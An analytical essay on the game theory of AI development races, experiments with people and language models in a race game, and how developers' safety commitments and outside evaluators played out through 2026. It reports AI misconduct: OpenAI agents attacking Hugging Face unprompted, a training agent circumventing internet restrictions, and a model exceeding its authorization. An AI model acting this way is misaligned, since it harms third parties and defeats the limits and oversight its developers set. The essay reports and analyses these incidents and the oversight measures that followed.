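Somewhat faster detection can also make things worse, even where much faster detection would help. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has an 8% chance of being rational. If the average detection delay is longer than 2.3, two rational firms can stop together. If it is between 0.6 and 2.3, they always race to disaster, because each waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If it is below 0.6, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will see the stop and respond quickly.

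### When firms can slow down and speed up again

AI developers can resume work after a pause, and safety research continues during it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which followed the September 2026 calls to slow down, adds both features. Each of two firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety. *Racing* means developing at speed 1, and *pacing* means developing at speed g to keep capability level with safety.

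The symbols a and b now describe profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate b. The discount rate is r. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the possible equilibria depend on whether the hazard is above or below each of two cutoffs. The last column uses a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5.

| What can happen | Hazard | In the example |
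|---|---|---|
| **Racing only** | Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 |
| **Racing or pacing** | Between the cutoffs | From 0.5 to 1 |
| **Pacing only** | Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 |

Pacing is better for both firms when the hazard is above the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(a − b). Here 1 − g is how much faster each firm advances if both race, and a − b is the rate at which their joint progress raises profits. Below the cutoff, racing is worth the risk even to firms that could trust each other completely.

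The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race no matter what the firm does. By slowing down, this firm gives up (1 − g)a in profit growth. If the hazard exceeds that amount, a firm with a small lead gains by slowing down alone for a while, because the danger depends on the leader's capability. The gain lasts only until the rival catches up, but it is enough to rule out an equilibrium in which both firms always race.

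(If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, the same cutoffs apply to a single "effective" hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

Between the cutoffs the firms are in something close to an assurance game. With a hazard of 0.9 and r = 3, pacing forever is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit and racing forever 0.345, yet each can be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival is willing to pace once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown makes both firms permanently safe. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader, less than the 0.345 from racing. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

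In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm behind races to catch up, so a leader that wants its rival to slow down too must be willing to lose its lead. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and existing technology would remain dangerous during the pause, unlike in the model with irreversible stopping.

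Pacing is more likely when safety progresses faster, because the safe speed is then closer to full speed and firms give up less by slowing to it. It is also more likely when the hazard is higher. Patience makes pacing more likely too if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because the worst risks of racing then come later.

### How long a lead can stay hidden

Developers often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag L, after which the firm deploys it and it starts to affect profits and risk. Both firms begin by pacing, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has stopped pacing. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can see the change, and keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing.

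With a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, solving their equations for a constant hazard gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Pacing impossible |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.75** | 0.27 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **0.99** | 1.50 |
| **1 or more** | Any lag |

Pacing is fragile just above the lower cutoff because it is only slightly better than racing there, so even a small secret lead is tempting. Firms can tolerate a lag nearly seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

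These lags are hard to convert into months. If one unit of time were a year, the longest lags at hazards of 0.9 and 0.6 would be about seven months and one month. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean that a firm valued a dollar of next year's profit at five cents today. With a rate of 1.2, which values that dollar at 30 cents, the longest lags rise to 1.93 and 0.30 years. Greater patience allows longer lags because a firm that cheats profits early and suffers from the race later.

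Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an independent evaluator working inside the company. This would shorten the lag without forcing anyone to release a model early. The conclusion fits this model better than the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where somewhat faster detection can destroy trust between firms that already doubt each other.

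### Two firms, one disaster and a known hazard

Both models have only two firms. The argument for the ceiling extends to more, as long as everyone sees every stop immediately. Each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will notice, and the last one still going has no reason to continue. Doubt about whether rivals will also hold back is a bigger problem in a larger group. If a developer has five rivals and thinks each has a 90% chance of holding back in return, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

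In these models, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a rival that ignores the slowdown does no harm until it catches up. If all the leading developers paused and open-weight developers did not, the frontier would not advance until the open-weight developers caught up, which would take about four months by Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. A developer that paused alone would usually have less time, because leads among the top developers have been short. It could use that time to find out whether its rivals will slow down, but it would lose its lead if they didn't.

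In both models, the disaster also ends every firm's profits. If an accident harmed only the developer responsible, its rivals would have less reason to slow down and might gain customers. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh leave out harm to the public. A firm that cared about that harm would be willing to slow down at a lower hazard than one that counted only its own profits.

The weakest assumption is probably that the hazard is known. No such disaster has happened, so nobody can estimate its chance from past cases, and developers disagree about it. Suppose one firm in the September example believes that the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The first firm would pace if its rival did, but the second would rather race even if it were sure that its rival would pace. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model. When perceptions differ, a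 developer might achieve more by sharing convincing evidence of the danger than by slowing down, because the evidence could raise its rival's estimate of the hazard enough that the rival would pace if the developer did. The rival may suspect, though, that the warning is only meant to slow it down.

### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can show whether people respond to a rival's restraint with their own when they could gain by exploiting it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) paired people as rival developers. In each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a safe opponent and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against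 an unsafe one.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But the winner then risked losing everything. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

In this game, a player can gain by not matching a rival's restraint. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and one player is always safe. The other earns 59 points if it is always safe too. If it chooses unsafe development just once, it wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected 99 points.

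Even so, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so than after their opponent had made a safe choice. They tended to play more safely when they were ahead, and kept taking risks when they fell behind. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task had almost no relation to how they played.

The size of the danger had less effect than theory would suggest. A standard model of how strategies spread in a population predicts 98% unsafe choices when the maximum risk is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between these two versions, a comparison they had planned before the experiment. The results about opponents and race position are weaker evidence because they come from exploratory analysis. The experiment also did not assign players to be ahead or behind, so those who fell behind may have differed in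 other ways.

If the pattern holds, it supports the idea that a slowdown works best when it comes from the leader. A leader that slows down shows restraint and also lets its rival catch up, which removes one of the rival's reasons for taking risks. A developer that is already behind also shows restraint by slowing down, but it falls further back and may find it harder to stick with its decision. However, the risk in this experiment fell only on the winner, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models one player's restraint can protect the other from a shared disaster.

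In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, later had seven language models play the same game and compared their choices with those of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

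The models also differed in how they responded to their opponents. The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of a person's next choice, accounting for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on who was ahead. Claude Opus 5 took risks almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its opponent's behavior did little to help predict its choices.

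These results are poor evidence about how companies would behave. Pham and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, about the game. Its answers were correct 97% of the time on the rules but only 22% of the time on how a move would change the race. The models' choices also depended heavily on the instructions. Describing a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk rather than highly cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

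## Safety commitments by AI developers and how rivals answered

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and their rivals' responses give some evidence of whether one developer's restraint leads others to follow. A *unilateral commitment* binds a developer whatever its rivals do, while a *conditional commitment* applies only as long as rivals do something similar.

Conditional promises seem well suited to an assurance game, where each player wants to hold back only if the other does, but they can't by themselves get either player to hold back. If two developers each promise to be careful as long as the other is, both keep their word whether both are careful or neither is.

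### Rivals copied the format

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It also committed Anthropic to pausing if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, regardless of what other developers did. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

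OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's policy with getting both companies to write frameworks. Lawmakers then put the idea of a framework into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

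OpenAI's framework has a similar structure. According to The Decoder, the 2025 version requires OpenAI to secure a model with "High" capability before release and a model with "Critical" capability during development. An internal group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's management decides.

A developer gives up little by adopting a framework like this while no model is near its thresholds. It could give up far more by promising to stop regardless of what rivals do, and that kind of promise did not spread in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on what rivals do. By early 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor.

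### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set itself four conditions for using the clause:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
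- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10, and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 but not to 3. If every developer followed the same rule honestly, none could undercut the others, so the clause could not start a downward spiral by itself. But a single careless developer could lead all the others to drop to just above its own level.

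The condition about overall risk might not prevent this. Once a dangerous system is widely available, a second one may add little danger, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards and still meet the condition. OpenAI would also judge for itself how much risk it was adding. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

The clause might also discourage rivals from weakening their safeguards. A rival that does so to get ahead gains less if OpenAI can respond by weakening its own, just as a price cut is less attractive when competitors can quickly match it. This works only if the rival is careless because it wants to beat OpenAI. It would not deter a developer that doubts the danger or releases an open-weight model for other reasons. And if a disaster would hurt everyone, OpenAI's response adds to the danger it is meant to discourage.

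### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

For AI that could greatly speed up research, Anthropic recommends much more than it commits to doing itself. It recommends that a developer of such AI show that even attackers backed by the most powerful states are unlikely to steal it. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research projects, detailed logs of its AI development and published reports, but Anthropic does not guarantee that its safeguards will reach the recommended level.

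Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, which are described in an appendix on competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for these is whether a model could compress two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one** | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
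| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument** | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| **A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first situation, a delay can last no longer than Anthropic's lead. That may not be long, since the lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasted about seven weeks up to June 2026. In the second situation, where Anthropic is level with its rivals, its promise to delay does not apply if even one of them is careless.

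Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

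Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected the promise to become too burdensome to keep, not because a rival had exploited a pause. Its reasoning resembled backward induction, in which a player works out in advance that a promise will not be worth keeping. Anthropic was also free to change its policy. Under the policy's own rules, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, could not cancel his bet without paying someone else.

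Anthropic had already loosened smaller promises. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that three months left too little time to improve its tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, because few employees could steal a model. It also added danger thresholds in these years, so the policy did not weaken in every way.

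Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has now largely given up on hard barriers to release and relies instead on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He also complains that Anthropic changed its requirements when they became inconvenient. His criticism is strongest on commitment, because a rival that reads the new policy learns what Anthropic intends but has less reason to believe that Anthropic would stop.

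But outsiders can check more of what the new policy requires. Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. It also aims to have outside experts review the risk reports, though it does not promise this for every one. These promises are cheaper to keep than the very expensive one Anthropic gave up, which nobody could easily check. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

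### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because of this attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement, but he did not ask companies to stop training models.

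Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone. They would have employee-like access and would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Amodei said some coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Google DeepMind among the supporters, and Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the opponents.

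Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. As in this case, a company may delay a model because it isn't ready, whatever its rivals do.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Four more companies had therefore accepted outside checks within 17 days of Amodei's essay. But the idea had become weaker as it spread, because a company can hire an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

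The companies took much longer to bring in evaluators than to promise to do so. Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after the essay, that it had begun giving access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI announced its pilot program on 16 November, 32 days after Anthropic.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also differed. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story). The access went to six researchers, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). OpenAI signed a safety agreement with four firms (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but researchers worry that its program won't be enough (NPR, *OpenAI announces new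 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Six METR staff with the widest access, and other organizations with less | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| **Subject** | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate set of questions for each organization |
| **Access** | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, unfinished models and other material, depending on the question |
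| **Contact with staff** | Encouraged | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |

Apollo, one of OpenAI's evaluators, will examine two important questions: whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. But an evaluator who studies one question for a few weeks may miss a broken promise elsewhere in the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such programs and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

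Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's program but argues that it falls short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He points out that OpenAI tied the program to the White House accord and did not mention that pledge. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, before Anthropic became more open in negotiations. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

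### What evaluators can reveal

Another METR project shows how useful and how limited such access can be. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. (Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from the evaluators it had promised in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).)

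METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI itself explained most of the acceleration. By that estimate, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for a slowdown while his company was speeding up. Most of the period came before the essay, and the company had not committed to a particular speed, so this does not prove that Anthropic broke a promise.

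METR also learned of models that outsiders could not see. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which it had finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic had therefore kept the first from the public for more than three months. A hidden lead like this makes it harder for firms to trust each other to slow down.

But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. It wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details might show others how to speed up. A developer may therefore have to give its rivals useful information in order to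 reassure them.

Outside review led to a public disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its own thresholds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. If she is right, the promises about "highly capable" models may have started to matter within nine months of Anthropic rewriting them.

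METR has some ties to the companies. It takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, but developers give it free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so a developer that disliked METR's findings could choose another next time, though rivals and journalists would probably notice.

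### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came closest to the situation Anthropic feared, in which one developer stops some of its work while others continue. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August.

In September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had not reliably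 kept to what it was authorized to do.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a few days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. After the September pause, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These developers had probably planned their models long before OpenAI paused, so the dates do not show that anyone exploited the pause.

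OpenAI also kept releasing models, with GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had planned to release an improved Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended date. Although OpenAI skipped a version of its top model, its two Astra releases were 75 days apart, close to the 69 days between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

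It is not clear when the September pause ended. OpenAI may have finished training GPT-6.2 Astra before the pause, so the model's release doesn't show that training had resumed. But in November OpenAI said METR would examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), which suggests large-scale training had resumed or was about to.

The pauses are a poor test of whether restraint spreads, because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and its new model had failed internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after similar but less severe incidents with its own models. Both companies may have been reacting to the same kind of problem rather than to each other. A better test would be a developer that slowed down when neither it nor its rivals had had an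 accident.

### How the promises compare

The table classifies the main commitments. The judgments about cost are rough, because developers do not publish what their safety measures cost them.

| Commitment | Unilateral or conditional | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's promise to pause (2023 to February 2026)** | Unilateral | Hardly | Low until safeguards fall behind, then very high |
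| **OpenAI's safeguards since April 2025** | Conditional on rivals' safeguards | Partly, since OpenAI must announce any adjustment | Moderate |
| **Anthropic's promises to delay, version 3.0** | Conditional on its lead or on rivals' safety | Hardly, since Anthropic judges the conditions | High, but only in certain situations |
| **Anthropic's risk reports and outside reviews** | Unilateral | Mostly | Low to moderate |
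| **Anthropic's outside evaluators** | Unilateral | Mostly, since METR can report limits on its access | Moderate, mainly the risk of leaking secrets |
| **OpenAI's outside evaluators** | Unilateral in form, but made in reply to Anthropic | Partly | Lower, because access is narrower |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | Unilateral, until OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards | Hardly | High |
| **White House accord** | Joint and voluntary | Depends on what auditors may publish | Low |

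The promises that outsiders can check most easily are mostly those that require a developer to give up the least. They may persuade rivals that the developer is honest about small things, but not that it would give up a large lead to keep a promise. OpenAI gave up a lot by pausing in September, but rivals had to rely on its own account of the pause.

### Do rivals follow restraint or exploit it?

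There is fairly good evidence that one developer can set a norm for others when the practice is visible and easy to adopt. After Anthropic published a framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own. Within a day of Amodei's promise about evaluators at Anthropic, Altman made a promise with the same main feature, so his was almost certainly a response. OpenAI had evaluators of its own about two months later.

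However, OpenAI might have admitted evaluators without Anthropic's example. It was under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and in November California sued it over that incident and dozens of others that the state described as a loss of control. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic's move may have affected the date and wording more than the decision.

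There is little direct evidence that rivals exploit restraint. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and rivals' releases during OpenAI's pauses would probably have happened anyway. But fear of exploitation can influence developers even if exploitation never happens, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its promise to pause. Counting only actual cases of exploitation would miss this effect, because a developer that expects to be exploited may never slow down.

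The history of these promises fits the view that developers keep them only while doing so is easy. Anthropic promised to pause, then loosened the promise before it had to act on it. OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if rivals were careless, and it narrowed Altman's promise when carrying it out. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about both companies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observing that even a well-meaning developer has valuable secrets to protect, so giving evaluators full access turned out to be burdensome and annoying.

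OpenAI's pauses are the main exception, since they were probably expensive. But OpenAI had not promised them in advance, so they show that a developer will sometimes stop when it sees a danger in its own systems, not that it would keep a promise made to reassure rivals if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Showing that would require a case where a developer reached a threshold it had set beforehand, stopped even though it would rather have continued, and stayed stopped while a rival moved ahead.

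### What the first mover may gain

A developer might still benefit from making a safety commitment first, for example in hiring. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says other companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top".

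This is Amodei's account of his own company's success, so he has an interest in it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice partly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. If Amodei is right, Anthropic's hiring advantage also fades as rivals copy the practice, though from a safety point of view that copying is the whole purpose. The people Anthropic has already hired may stay, like the customers a firm keeps after a rival matches its price.

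Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence on others but also speeds up the field, which is a difficulty for the strategy.

Trust could also be worth money. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing for what might be the largest stock market listing ever, and a report from METR may reassure some investors and business customers more than the company's own word. But the share of firms paying Anthropic had been rising strongly since 2025, before it gave evaluators this kind of access, so the rise cannot show that safety commitments brought in customers.

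The most lasting gain may come from laws that make rivals do what the first mover already does. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, as The Decoder reports. In November Amodei proposed national legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic already had much of this in place, so its rivals would have more to change. Such a law would also remove the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its promise to pause, because a developer would no longer have to slow down alone. (Amodei noted in September that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. The law could benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer.)

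A law does not automatically make a company's voluntary promises binding. Anthropic, for example, addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document and remains free to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy.
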